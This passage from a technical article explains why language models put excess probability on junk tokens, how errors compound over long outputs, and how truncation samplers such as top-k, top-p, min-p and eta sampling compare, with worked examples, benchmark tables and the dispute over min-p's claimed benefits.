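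The size of the shifts depended on the architecture. They stayed close to zero in a dense network, which uses all its parameters for every token. Some were very large in a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through a few selected parts, so that a tiny rounding difference can change the selection. The averages that Yu and colleagues report for one such model after reinforcement learning imply that at least one sampled token was more than 100 times as likely in the training engine as in the inference engine.

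For a dense model, then, numerical noise is negligible compared with the errors from training. For a mixture-of-experts model, a designer who estimates M(C) with one engine and samples with another may be measuring a somewhat different distribution from the one the quantilizer uses.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of drawing a junk token at each step and is otherwise perfect. The chance of at least one junk token in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The junk raises the training loss by at most −ln(0.999), about 0.001 nats per token. At a perplexity of 21, removing all the junk would lower the perplexity by about 0.02.

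| Junk chance per token | Maximum cost per token (nats) | At least one in 100 tokens | In 1,000 tokens | In 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In practice, the probability of a junk token varies from step to step, but the chance of at least one junk token in the output is at most the sum of these probabilities. A higher temperature raises the probability at every step, which is one reason long outputs tend to become incoherent at high temperatures.

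LeBrun and colleagues tested whether longer sequences have larger errors simply because they contain more tokens. They multiplied the average error per token by the sequence length, and the actual errors were larger than this estimate. Tokens in longer sequences therefore had larger errors on average. The models' own earlier mistakes can't explain this, because the models only scored sequences drawn from the artificial language.

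When a model generates text, its mistakes become part of the context for everything that follows. The smoothed 5-gram model of Hewitt and colleagues is an extreme example. Once it draws a word from outside its counts, the four words it uses to predict the next one form a sequence that never appeared in training, so it draws the next word from the uniform distribution. That word is almost certainly out of place too. The model can recover only if its random words happen to form a sequence from the training data. The unsmoothed version never draws a word from outside its counts, and its text stays locally coherent.

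A neural network has no such cliff. It has seen typing errors and quoted nonsense, and it can often carry on sensibly after a strange word. But maximum likelihood does little to teach it how. The divergence over a whole text is a sum over its steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,M(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here x_{<t} is the text before step t, which always comes from P. If people never write a particular opening, it has weight zero, and the model can continue it in any way without raising the loss.

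The damage from a slip depends on how quickly the model recovers. If a model slips with probability 0.1% per token and recovers with probability 10% per token, about 1% of a very long text will be in the bad state. If it recovers with probability 0.1% per token, the share rises to half. Some slips do harm even if the model recovers immediately, such as a wrong digit in the account number of an otherwise correct payment order.

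### Does the error have to grow with length?

Researchers in imitation learning, where programs learn tasks from demonstrations, have long studied how errors compound. If a self-driving car drifts toward the edge of the road, its camera shows a view that careful drivers never recorded, so the car may steer badly and drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because of such compounding, the bound on regret (how much worse the learner does than the expert) grows with the square of the task's length.

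The square arises because one mistake can spoil every step after it. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε per step in situations the expert would meet, and never recovers from the first one. Summed over the steps where the first mistake could happen, the expected number of spoiled steps in a task of length T is at most about εT²/2. With ε = 0.1%, the exact expected number is about 5 tokens in an output of 100 and about 368 in an output of 1,000. If the learner recovered immediately after every mistake, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 1.

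Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several episodes in which the learner gradually takes over from the expert, so that it also learns from situations its own behavior leads to. They tested this on a racing game and a Mario game. The equivalent for a language model would be to have people write good continuations of the model's flawed drafts, which is much more expensive than collecting existing text.

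The quadratic bound assumes that the error rate per step stays the same as demonstrations get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that maximum likelihood can do better, because a longer demonstration also contains more information. Their analysis compares distributions over whole sequences, using the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D^2(P,M)=\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{M(x)}\right)^2.$$

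Let Π be the set of models that training can choose from, n the number of demonstrations, and R the range of the total reward for a task. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 4R\,D^2(P,M)\;\le\; \frac{8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound. The key step in the proof is that the learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether we follow the expert's path or the learner's, so good imitation on the expert's path carries over to the learner's.

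The result assumes that the total reward has a fixed range, which is reasonable if the only question is whether the finished action is catastrophic. It also assumes that the set of models does not become more complex as sequences get longer, which is often reasonable because a transformer uses the same parameters at every step. The set must also contain the expert's exact behavior, which is a much stronger requirement.

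People also vary in what they do in the same situation, and a quantilizer relies on that variation. When the expert varies, Foster and colleagues still get an error bound that doesn't grow with length, provided the range of the total reward is fixed. But in general this bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. If each step can add its own reward or harm, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, and no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case.

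A bound that doesn't grow with length can still be too large to be useful. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln|Π| is about 11 billion. The bound for a consistent expert guarantees nothing until n, the number of demonstrations, reaches about 90 billion. In practice, networks learn from far fewer demonstrations, but counting their possible settings doesn't explain how they can.

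Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. Regret didn't grow significantly with length in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow in a language task, where a transformer had to close three kinds of brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer bracket sequences requiring a more complex expert. Long documents are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, since the writer of an argument or a program has more to keep track of as it gets longer.

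What happens when no available model matches the expert exactly is the subject of Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They show that the error of maximum likelihood can then grow in proportion to length, even if the set contains a model whose error is small. An invented example with texts of 1,000 tokens shows how this can happen. Suppose training can choose between only two models:

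- Model A is nearly perfect, but for 0.1% of human texts it gives every token a tenth of its true probability. It never produces junk.
- Model B has a 0.1% chance of producing a junk token at each step and is otherwise perfect.

Model A makes 0.1% of texts 10^1000 times too unlikely, which adds 0.001 × ln(10^1000), or about 2.3 nats per text, to its average loss. Model B's errors add about 1 nat per text, so maximum likelihood favors B, even though 63% of its outputs contain junk. This is the same mass-covering preference as before, and its effect gets worse with length because B's chance of producing junk rises with every token, while the share of texts A omits stays at 0.1%.

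Language models are probably in this situation to some degree, since Finlayson and colleagues' argument about the output layer implies that they can't represent every possible table of probabilities. How much this matters depends on the kind of mismatch. Foster and colleagues show that the error needn't grow with length if some available model is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence, a measure that becomes very large when a model assigns far too little probability to even a few human texts.

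Changing the loss helps only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can, in the worst case, produce a model whose error is larger than the best available model's by a factor at least proportional to the output's length. A different estimator keeps that factor constant, but it requires solving an optimization problem that is impractical for large models. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor, even for a simplified family of language models with fixed features.

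## How do top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling remove the tail?

Changing the training loss removes only part of the excess mass, so engineers usually leave the trained model alone and change how they sample from it. At each step, a truncation rule selects a set A of allowed tokens. The sampler sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 1:

$$M_{\text{trunc}}(x)=\begin{cases}M(x)/Z & \text{if } x\in A\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\qquad Z=\sum_{x\in A}M(x).$$

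Z is the total probability of the kept tokens. If Z is 0.8, each kept token becomes 1.25 times as likely as before. The sampler applies the rule separately to each next-token distribution, so it truncates individual tokens rather than whole actions.

The rules differ only in how they choose A. Some can leave A empty, in which case the sampler takes the most likely token. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) includes this convention in its definition.

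### The main rules

Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens. The sampler sorts the vocabulary by probability, keeps the first k tokens and drops the rest:

$$A=\{x:\ \mathrm{rank}(x)\le k\}.$$

In top-k sampling, k is commonly set to 40 or 50. The number of tokens kept doesn't depend on how the probability is distributed, so with k = 40 the rule keeps 40 tokens whether there is one sensible next word or a thousand.

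Nucleus sampling, or top-p, fixes the kept mass instead. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced it to cut off what they call the "unreliable tail" of the distribution. The sampler sorts the tokens from most to least likely, x₁, x₂ and so on, adds up their probabilities from the top, and stops as soon as the total reaches p:

$$A=\{x_1,\dots,x_j\},\qquad j=\min\Big\{m:\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}M(x_i)\ge p\Big\}.$$

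With p at 0.9 or 0.95, the usual settings, A can contain one token or tens of thousands.

Min-p sampling compares every token with the most likely one. The sampler finds the highest probability, multiplies it by a fraction b, and keeps the tokens that are at least that likely:

$$A=\{x:\ M(x)\ge b\cdot\max_y M(y)\}.$$

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues proposed min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) and recommended a b of 0.05 to 0.1. At 0.05, min-p keeps a token if it is at least a twentieth as likely as the most likely token.

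Hewitt and colleagues proposed two rules of their own. Epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed threshold ε. Eta sampling lowers the threshold when the distribution is spread out:

$$A=\{x:\ M(x)>\eta\},\qquad \eta=\min\left(\varepsilon,\ \alpha e^{-h}\right),$$

where h is the entropy of M at that step and α is a constant, which they set to √ε. For equally likely tokens, e^−h is the probability of each one, so a thousand of them give 0.001. With ε = 0.0003, eta sampling behaves just like epsilon sampling until the distribution is as spread out as about 58 equally likely tokens. Beyond that point, its threshold falls.

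### Two contexts

Suppose that in one context people only ever use four words, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The other 0.02 lies evenly on 50,000 junk tokens, which comes to four in ten million each. In a second, much flatter context, there are 1,000 good words with a probability of 0.00095 each, and the remaining 0.05 lies on 49,000 junk tokens, at about one in a million each. Plain sampling would draw junk 2% of the time in the peaked context and 5% of the time in the flat one. With the temperature at 1, the rules give these results:

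| Rule | Peaked: good words kept | Peaked: junk kept | Flat: good words kept | Flat: junk kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | All 4 | 36 tokens | 40 of 1,000 | None |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.90 and 0.05 | None | All 1,000 | None |
| Min-p, b = 0.05 | 0.90 and 0.05 | None | All 1,000 | None |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | All 4 | None | All 1,000 | None |

With k = 40, top-k keeps the only four good words in the peaked context, along with 36 junk tokens. These do little harm at temperature 1, because the chance of drawing one of them is only 0.0015%. Top-k does much worse in the flat context, where it removes 960 good words with a total probability of 0.91 and makes each of the 40 remaining words 26 times as likely.

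Top-p and min-p both remove the words with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. Top-p removes them because the probabilities of the first two words already add up to 0.95. Min-p removes them because they fall below its cutoff of 0.045, which is a twentieth of the most likely word's probability of 0.90.

Top-p gets a perfect result in the flat context only because the good words' probabilities happen to add up to exactly 0.95. If they added up to 0.94, top-p would fill the gap with about 8,200 junk tokens and draw one of them about 1% of the time. If they added up to 0.97, it would drop 20 good words. A fixed p keeps all the good words and no junk only if the excess mass in that context is 1 − p.

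Epsilon sampling works in both contexts, but it fails if we make the second one even flatter. If 10,000 good words have probability 0.000095 each, none reaches the 0.0003 threshold, and the sampler falls back on the single most likely token. Min-p keeps all 10,000. So does eta sampling, which matches epsilon sampling in the two original contexts. If the remaining 0.05 of probability is spread evenly over 40,000 junk tokens, eta sampling's threshold is about 0.0000013, just above each junk token's probability of 0.00000125.

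### When should a sampler cut a word?

Hewitt and colleagues treat a language model as the true distribution plus a little near-uniform smoothing, and they derive two principles from this. Under the absolute principle, the sampler should keep any token whose probability is much higher than smoothing alone would give it, because people must sometimes use that token. In the earlier example, smoothing gives a token that people never use in the context a probability of about four in a million.

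The relative principle deals with flat distributions, in which even good words have tiny probabilities. Hewitt and colleagues assume that smoothing is weaker in these distributions, so a low probability alone is not good evidence against a word. The sampler should cut a word only if it is also improbable relative to the rest of the distribution. Eta sampling follows both principles by cutting only words that fall below both the absolute and the relative threshold.

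Top-p violates the absolute principle because it can drop a word with a probability of almost 1 − p. If a document begins with "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 as the next word, so top-p with p = 0.95 drops every other word. Finlayson and colleagues report that a GPT-2 model gives "J" a probability of 0.014 and "Glover" 0.006 in this context. Even 0.006 is more than a thousand times what near-uniform smoothing could give to an unused token. Eta sampling allows several continuations. Min-p, which came later than these principles, also drops every alternative to "Trump", because its cutoff at b = 0.05 is 0.048 and the alternatives together have only 0.04.

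Top-k and epsilon sampling violate the relative principle. When a document begins with "The", top-p sampling with GPT-2 allows more than ten thousand possible next words, and epsilon sampling would need an impractically low threshold to allow as many.

But keeping more words isn't always better. Hewitt and colleagues also gave the model a list of countries and their capitals that stopped just before Ghana's capital. Top-p allowed only the right answer, while epsilon and eta sampling also allowed wrong ones. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that top-p may be better for answering questions. People sometimes write the wrong capital, and neither principle was meant to remove human mistakes.

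If the smoothing model were exactly right and its constants known, a threshold of the eta form would remove every token that people never use, and no lower threshold could guarantee that. In practice, Hewitt and colleagues have to choose ε by testing, and they suggest a value of about 0.0009, more than 200 times the bound of four in a million. Either the excess probability is spread much less evenly than they assume, or text improves when the sampler also drops some words that people do use.

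Some evidence suggests that the excess is uneven. *Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) plots the scores that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to its whole vocabulary before softmax. Most of the scores followed a bell curve, with a few likely tokens far above it. Softmax turns a bell curve of scores into a log-normal distribution of probabilities, in which some junk tokens are far more likely than others. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1.9, about 70 of 50,000 junk tokens have at least 49 times the average junk probability. The plot comes from a single reasoning problem and a post-trained model, so the exact shape could well differ in a pure imitator. But any unevenness in the tail makes the threshold harder to choose.

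### What a threshold can guarantee

Finlayson and colleagues use their limit on overestimation to prove a guarantee that holds however the excess probability is distributed among tokens. If, as before, M(x) ≥ e^−δ P(x) for every token x in the context, a sampler that keeps only tokens with M(x) > 1 − e^−δ will never draw a token whose true probability is zero.

The limit itself takes one line to derive:

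$$M(x)-P(x)=\sum_{y\ne x}\bigl(P(y)-M(y)\bigr)\le (1-e^{-\delta})\sum_{y\ne x}P(y)\le 1-e^{-\delta}.$$

If P(x) is zero, M(x) is at most 1 − e^−δ, so the threshold removes x. If the assumption holds at every step, the finished text also has nonzero probability under P, because that probability is the product of the nonzero probabilities at each step.

This guarantee requires a threshold that removes many good words. Suppose the model gives each of the four good words in the peaked context 98% of its true probability. The safe threshold is then 0.02, equal to the excess mass, because all of that mass could be on one token. This removes the good words at 0.02 and 0.01. In the flat context the safe threshold is 0.05, which removes all 1,000 good words. If the model might give some token only half its true probability, the threshold is 0.5, and at most one token can pass.

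A threshold of 0.0003 is safe only if the model never underestimates any token's probability by more than 0.03%. No one has shown that a language model is that accurate, and the measured errors of small models suggest that they are far less accurate. The theorem explains why cutting at a threshold can work, but the thresholds used in practice rely on the excess probability being spread thinly over many tokens.

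The guarantee also doesn't limit how small a nonzero probability can be. Under the theorem, a particular typing error counts as a legitimate token even if only one writer in a billion would make it.

Another limit of thresholds is that they can only remove the least probable tokens. After "Taylor", GPT-2 XL gives a probability of 0.22% to the fragment "Sw" and 0.17% to the surname "Hanson". Finlayson and colleagues consider "Sw" a questionable continuation and think its probability is probably higher because its output weights are similar to those of "Swift". A threshold that keeps "Hanson" must also keep "Sw", because "Sw" is more probable.

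Finlayson and colleagues' alternative, basis-aware sampling, uses the output weights to tell such cases apart. If training has reached the lowest loss the output layer allows, the true distribution must satisfy a set of linear equations involving those weights and the model's probabilities. For each candidate token, the sampler searches for a distribution that satisfies the equations, stays within the limit δ, and gives the token zero probability. If there isn't one, the token's true probability must be above zero, so the sampler keeps it. The full search took more than a minute even with a commercial solver, so they use a reduced set of equations, which cuts the average time to about 0.1 seconds per token.

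### Rules that adapt to the shape of the distribution

Typical decoding, from Meister and colleagues, keeps tokens that are about as surprising as the model expects the next token to be. It measures how far each token's surprisal, −ln M(x), is from the entropy h, and keeps the closest tokens until their total probability reaches p. This can remove the most likely token. If one token has a probability of 0.3 and 700 others have 0.001 each, the entropy is 5.2. The unlikely tokens' surprisal of 6.9 is closer to the entropy than the top token's 1.2, so with p = 0.5 the sampler keeps 500 of the unlikely tokens and drops the likely one.

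The top-nσ rule of Tang and colleagues works on the scores. If s(x) is the score of token x and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores, it keeps the tokens with

$$s(x)\ge \max_y s(y)-n\sigma.$$

Top-nσ sampling keeps the tokens whose scores (logits) are within n standard deviations (σ) of the highest score, and the recommended setting is n = 1. At temperature 1, the gap between two scores is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, so this rule is the same as min-p with b = e^−nσ. If σ is 1.9, b is about 0.15, which is stricter than the usual min-p settings.

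Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, remove the setting altogether. Their threshold is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token:

$$A=\Big\{x:\ M(x)\ge \sum_y M(y)^2\Big\}.$$

The threshold never exceeds the highest probability, so the rule always keeps at least one token. The threshold is also never lower than e^−h, so the rule is at least as strict as eta sampling with any α up to 1. In the peaked context the threshold is 0.81, and the rule keeps only the top word. In the flat context it is 0.0009, just low enough to keep all 1,000 good words. But if half of those words had a probability of 0.0012 and half 0.0007, the threshold would be 0.00097, and the rule would drop the 500 less likely good words, which together account for 35% of the probability.

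Min-k, which Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, propose, looks for a cliff in the sorted scores s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … and cuts there. It gives each position i the weight

$$w_i=\frac{s_i-s_{i+1}}{i\,(s_1-s_{\text{last}})}$$

and keeps the tokens down to the position with the largest weight. The division by i favors drops near the top. In the peaked context, the largest drop by far comes after the fourth word, where the good words end. It is 10.1, but dividing by 4 leaves 2.5, and the drop of 2.9 after the first word beats it. Min-k therefore keeps only the top word.

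In the flat context the only drop is after the thousandth word, so the rule keeps exactly the right set. But that drop of 6.8 becomes only 0.0068 after division by 1,000. If one good word were just 1% more likely than the others, the drop after it would be 0.01, which is larger, and Min-k would discard the other 999. To keep flat scores from reducing the set to a single token, Ding and colleagues set a minimum number of tokens, equal to 3 divided by the range of the scores and rounded down. The range here is 6.8, so the minimum is zero and the safeguard has no effect.

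### Temperature before or after truncation

Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At temperature 2 it takes square roots, which raises the total probability of the 50,000 junk tokens in the peaked context from 2% to 96%. If a sampler truncates first, it chooses the allowed set A from the original distribution, and the temperature then only redistributes probability within A. If it applies the temperature first, it chooses A from the flattened distribution.

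| Rule in the peaked context | Allowed set, truncation first | Allowed set, temperature 2 first | Chance of junk, temperature first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 4 good, 36 junk | 4 good, 36 junk | 1.6% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 2 good | 4 good, about 47,400 junk | 95.5% |
| Min-p, b = 0.05 | 2 good | 4 good | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4 good | 4 good | 0 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0003 | 4 good | 4 good, 50,000 junk | 95.7% |
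| Typical, p = 0.95 | 2 good | About 49,600 junk | 100% |
| p-less | 1 good | 4 good | 0 |
| Top-nσ (n = 1) and Min-k | 1 good | 1 good | 0 |

At high temperature, top-p must include many tail tokens to reach 95% of the probability. Eta sampling keeps every token, because the junk tokens raise the entropy so much that the threshold falls below the probability of a single junk token. Typical decoding does worst, because it keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy, and those are now the junk tokens. Min-p loosens more slowly. At temperature T, it keeps tokens that were originally at least b^T times as likely as the top token, so a b of 0.05 at temperature 2 is equivalent to a cutoff of 0.0025 on the original probabilities.

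An example from Nguyen and colleagues shows the same loosening with real probabilities. Their prompt explains that a rainbow comes from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At temperature 1, the model gives "light" 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%, so min-p with b = 0.1 would keep only "light". At temperature 3, these probabilities become 34.4% and 8.1%, and min-p with the same b keeps both words but narrowly excludes "water", at 3.4%.

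Applying temperature before or after truncation makes no difference to the allowed set for top-k, because temperature doesn't change the tokens' ranking. Tang and colleagues prove the same for top-nσ. Dividing all the scores by T divides both the standard deviation and each token's distance from the top score by T, so the same tokens stay within the cutoff. The same argument covers the weights in Min-k, and Ding and colleagues calculate their minimum set size before applying the temperature. Raising the temperature can still produce more junk from a fixed set. At temperature 2, top-k keeps the same 36 junk tokens, but the chance of drawing one rises a thousandfold.

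For the other rules in the table, applying temperature before or after truncation can change which tokens are kept. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) describes p-less as unaffected by temperature, but Tan and colleagues calculate its threshold after applying the temperature. In the peaked context, the threshold falls from 0.81 at temperature 1 to 0.0009 at temperature 2.

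Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature before truncation by default, while llama.cpp truncates first. Using temperature first, they counted the allowed tokens at each step for ten post-trained models. When they raised the temperature from 1 to 2, the median count rose from 2 to about 90,000 for top-p at 0.9, from 1 to 14 for min-p at 0.1, and from 1 to 21 for p-less, but stayed at 1 for top-nσ.

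Another test reversed the order, choosing the set before applying temperature, to check whether the growing set damaged the text at high temperatures. With the set chosen at temperature 1, the judged quality of min-p and p-less text stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 10 up to temperature 3, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 in the default order. Top-p text recovered only partly. The median top-p set at temperature 1 was tiny, but the mean was 73 tokens, because top-p includes tail tokens at uncertain steps even at that temperature.

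Below temperature 1 the effect reverses, and applying temperature first makes most of these rules stricter. At temperature 0.5, min-p with b = 0.05 then keeps only tokens that were originally at least 22% as likely as the top one. The order seems to matter little at ordinary settings. La Rosa tested both orders for top-p and min-p at temperatures of 0.7 and 1, and accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions changed by at most 4 points. The two orders are the same sampler at temperature 1, so any difference there is noise. At higher temperatures, a setting like "top-p 0.95, temperature 1.5" can mean two very different samplers, depending on which order the software uses.

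## Does removing the tail improve the output, and for which models?

Removing the tail made a large difference for GPT-2. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a pure imitator with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web pages it hadn't seen. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each sampling method and measured the passages' perplexity under the same model.

| Text | Perplexity | Passages stuck in a loop | Human-likeness score |
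|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% | |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Always the most likely token | 1.50 | 73.66% | |

If M were equal to P, the model's average loss would be the same on its own plain samples as on human text. Instead, the loss on its own samples is higher by ln(22.73/12.38), or about 0.6 nats per token. The loss on human text is the entropy of P plus KL(P‖M), while the loss on the model's own samples is the entropy of M. So the entropy of M must exceed that of P by at least about 0.6 nats per token. This shows, on real text, that GPT-2's distribution was much too spread out, though it doesn't measure the excess mass.

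Holtzman and colleagues think an unlikely token creates an odd context, which makes the model's next predictions worse. In one sample drawn without truncation, a news story about stranded whales turns into a report on the migration of the "umidauda", apparently a bird.

A match in perplexity is weak evidence of quality, since almost any method can achieve it with tuning. Here, a temperature slightly above 0.9 would be enough. The last column of the table therefore also uses human ratings. For each method, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 texts was, and a classifier used these ratings and the model's probabilities to predict whether a text was human or machine-written. The score is high when the classifier fails.

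Truncation breaks this test, because a human text that contains even one removed token has probability zero under the truncated model, so the classifier can immediately identify it as human. Top-k and top-p at first scored close to 0, although people liked their output. Holtzman and colleagues then mixed 10% of the full distribution back in, so 0.97 is the score for a blend of top-p and plain sampling.

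### Larger models and other rules

Hewitt and colleagues compared sampling rules on four sizes of GPT-2 using MAUVE, an automatic score that is high when generated texts resemble human texts in quality and variety. They took the scores for plain sampling from earlier work by Pillutla and colleagues.

| GPT-2 model | Plain sampling | Top-p | Eta sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (124 million parameters) | 0.589 | 0.874 | 0.880 |
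| Medium (355 million) | 0.373 | 0.917 | 0.920 |
| Large (774 million) | 0.845 | 0.932 | 0.935 |
| XL (1.5 billion) | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.942 |

Truncation helped the two smaller models far more than the two larger ones. Four models, one of them an outlier, are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect this result if better training leaves less junk to remove. The choice of truncation rule made almost no difference to the score.

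Human readers preferred eta sampling to top-p in a test by Hewitt and colleagues. Paid workers saw the first 35 tokens of a document and the last 70 tokens of two possible versions, each at least 900 tokens long, and chose which ending more plausibly came from the same document. In about 300 comparisons with GPT-2 Large, they favored eta sampling by 53% to 40% (p = 0.014). The test isn't very sensitive, since even the real human ending beat top-p by only 56% to 43% and eta sampling by 53% to 42% in a smaller study. The workers never saw plain samples, so the result compares truncation rules and doesn't show that truncation helps.

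Truncation can also prolong repetition. Once a text has started to repeat itself, the model gives a high probability to further repetition, and a strict truncation rule may remove every token that would end it. Hewitt and colleagues prompted models with the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies, repeating the last three tokens of each opening five more times. With top-p, GPT-2 Large went on repeating in 47% of its completions, compared with 26% for eta sampling and 23% for epsilon sampling. For GPT-2 XL, the figures were 27%, 12% and 11%.

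### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their main results are for Mistral 7B on two benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options each) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Temperature | GPQA: plain | GPQA: top-p | GPQA: min-p | GSM8K: plain | GSM8K: top-p | GSM8K: min-p |
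|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 22.8 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The GPQA scores are less impressive than they look, because random guessing would score 25%. At temperature 3, min-p keeps the model naming one of the options, but its accuracy is no better than chance. GSM8K is more informative. Min-p has a clear lead from temperature 1 upward, but its own score falls with each increase in temperature, so 1.5 is a poor choice for anyone who wants correct answers.

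Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence for min-p in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that it doesn't support the claims. In a blog post of the same name, Schaeffer (2025) traces the project to a Stanford PhD student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that all the sampling methods were roughly the same and that he could make any of them look best by choosing which results to present.

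The reanalysis starts with the human ratings, which Nguyen and colleagues had collected for plain sampling, top-p and min-p. They left the plain-sampling scores, a third of the data, out of their paper and pooled all the conditions into one test, including a condition in which top-p ran with p = 0.1, a very strict setting. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the high-diversity conditions, comparing min-p with each of the other two samplers on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p scored significantly higher in 5 of the 12 tests at the 5% level. After a correction for running 12 tests, only its advantage in quality over plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. At temperature 1, the 53 raters gave min-p and plain sampling nearly the same scores for quality and diversity.

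Schaeffer and colleagues then ran a much larger search on GSM8K, testing the pretrained and post-trained versions of nine models at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. A sampler with more settings has more chances at a lucky high score, so they drew the same number of settings for each sampler and compared the best scores. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the other samplers. With a second prompt format, which Nguyen and colleagues said was the right one for most of these models, min-p did better on two models, but the overall result did not change.

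They found similar problems in the comparisons judged by a language model. Min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain sampling. Where two scores were available, the paper reported the higher one for min-p (52.0% rather than 50.1%) and the lower one for top-p (50.1% rather than 50.4%).

Nguyen and colleagues accepted some of this. They added the missing ratings to the published version and withdrew their claim that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, a count based on a search for the string "min-p". They also ran a second human study with a more reasonable top-p setting and a full story instead of three short paragraphs. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the new data as showing that min-p leads only in conditions where its own scores are lower, such as at temperature 2 rather than 1.

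The disagreement over the benchmarks is partly about what to compare. *Turning Up the Heat* defends comparing samplers at fixed temperatures on the grounds that users pick a temperature and keep it. Schaeffer and colleagues compare the best score each sampler reaches at any temperature. Their search includes temperatures close to zero, where every sampler picks nearly the same tokens, so a tie between the best scores isn't surprising and doesn't show that the samplers tie at temperature 1.

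The fixed-temperature comparison is more relevant to a quantilizer than the best score, because a quantilizer needs varied samples from a distribution close to the human one, which means a temperature near 1. The best score matters to someone who only wants the right answer to a word problem. In the fixed-temperature comparison, top-p raised Mistral 7B's GSM8K score by 10 points over plain sampling, and min-p raised it by 13. Both rules beat plain sampling, which is much more important than the 3-point difference between them.

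### Newer models at ordinary temperatures

Those 10 points could be specific to Mistral 7B. La Rosa tested thirteen post-trained open models, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions. Each model answered 50 questions per task, three times each, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. La Rosa also ran ten of the models with top-k at 40, top-p at 0.95, min-p at 0.05 and top-nσ at 1, and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

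Under plain sampling, six of the thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. These are the results for five of the models, where an answer "ran out of room" if it was still going after 1,024 tokens:

| Model | Accuracy at 0.7 | At 1.0 | At 1.3 | Ran out of room at 0.7 | At 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 11% | 86% |
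| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 29% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 9% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 10% | 12% |

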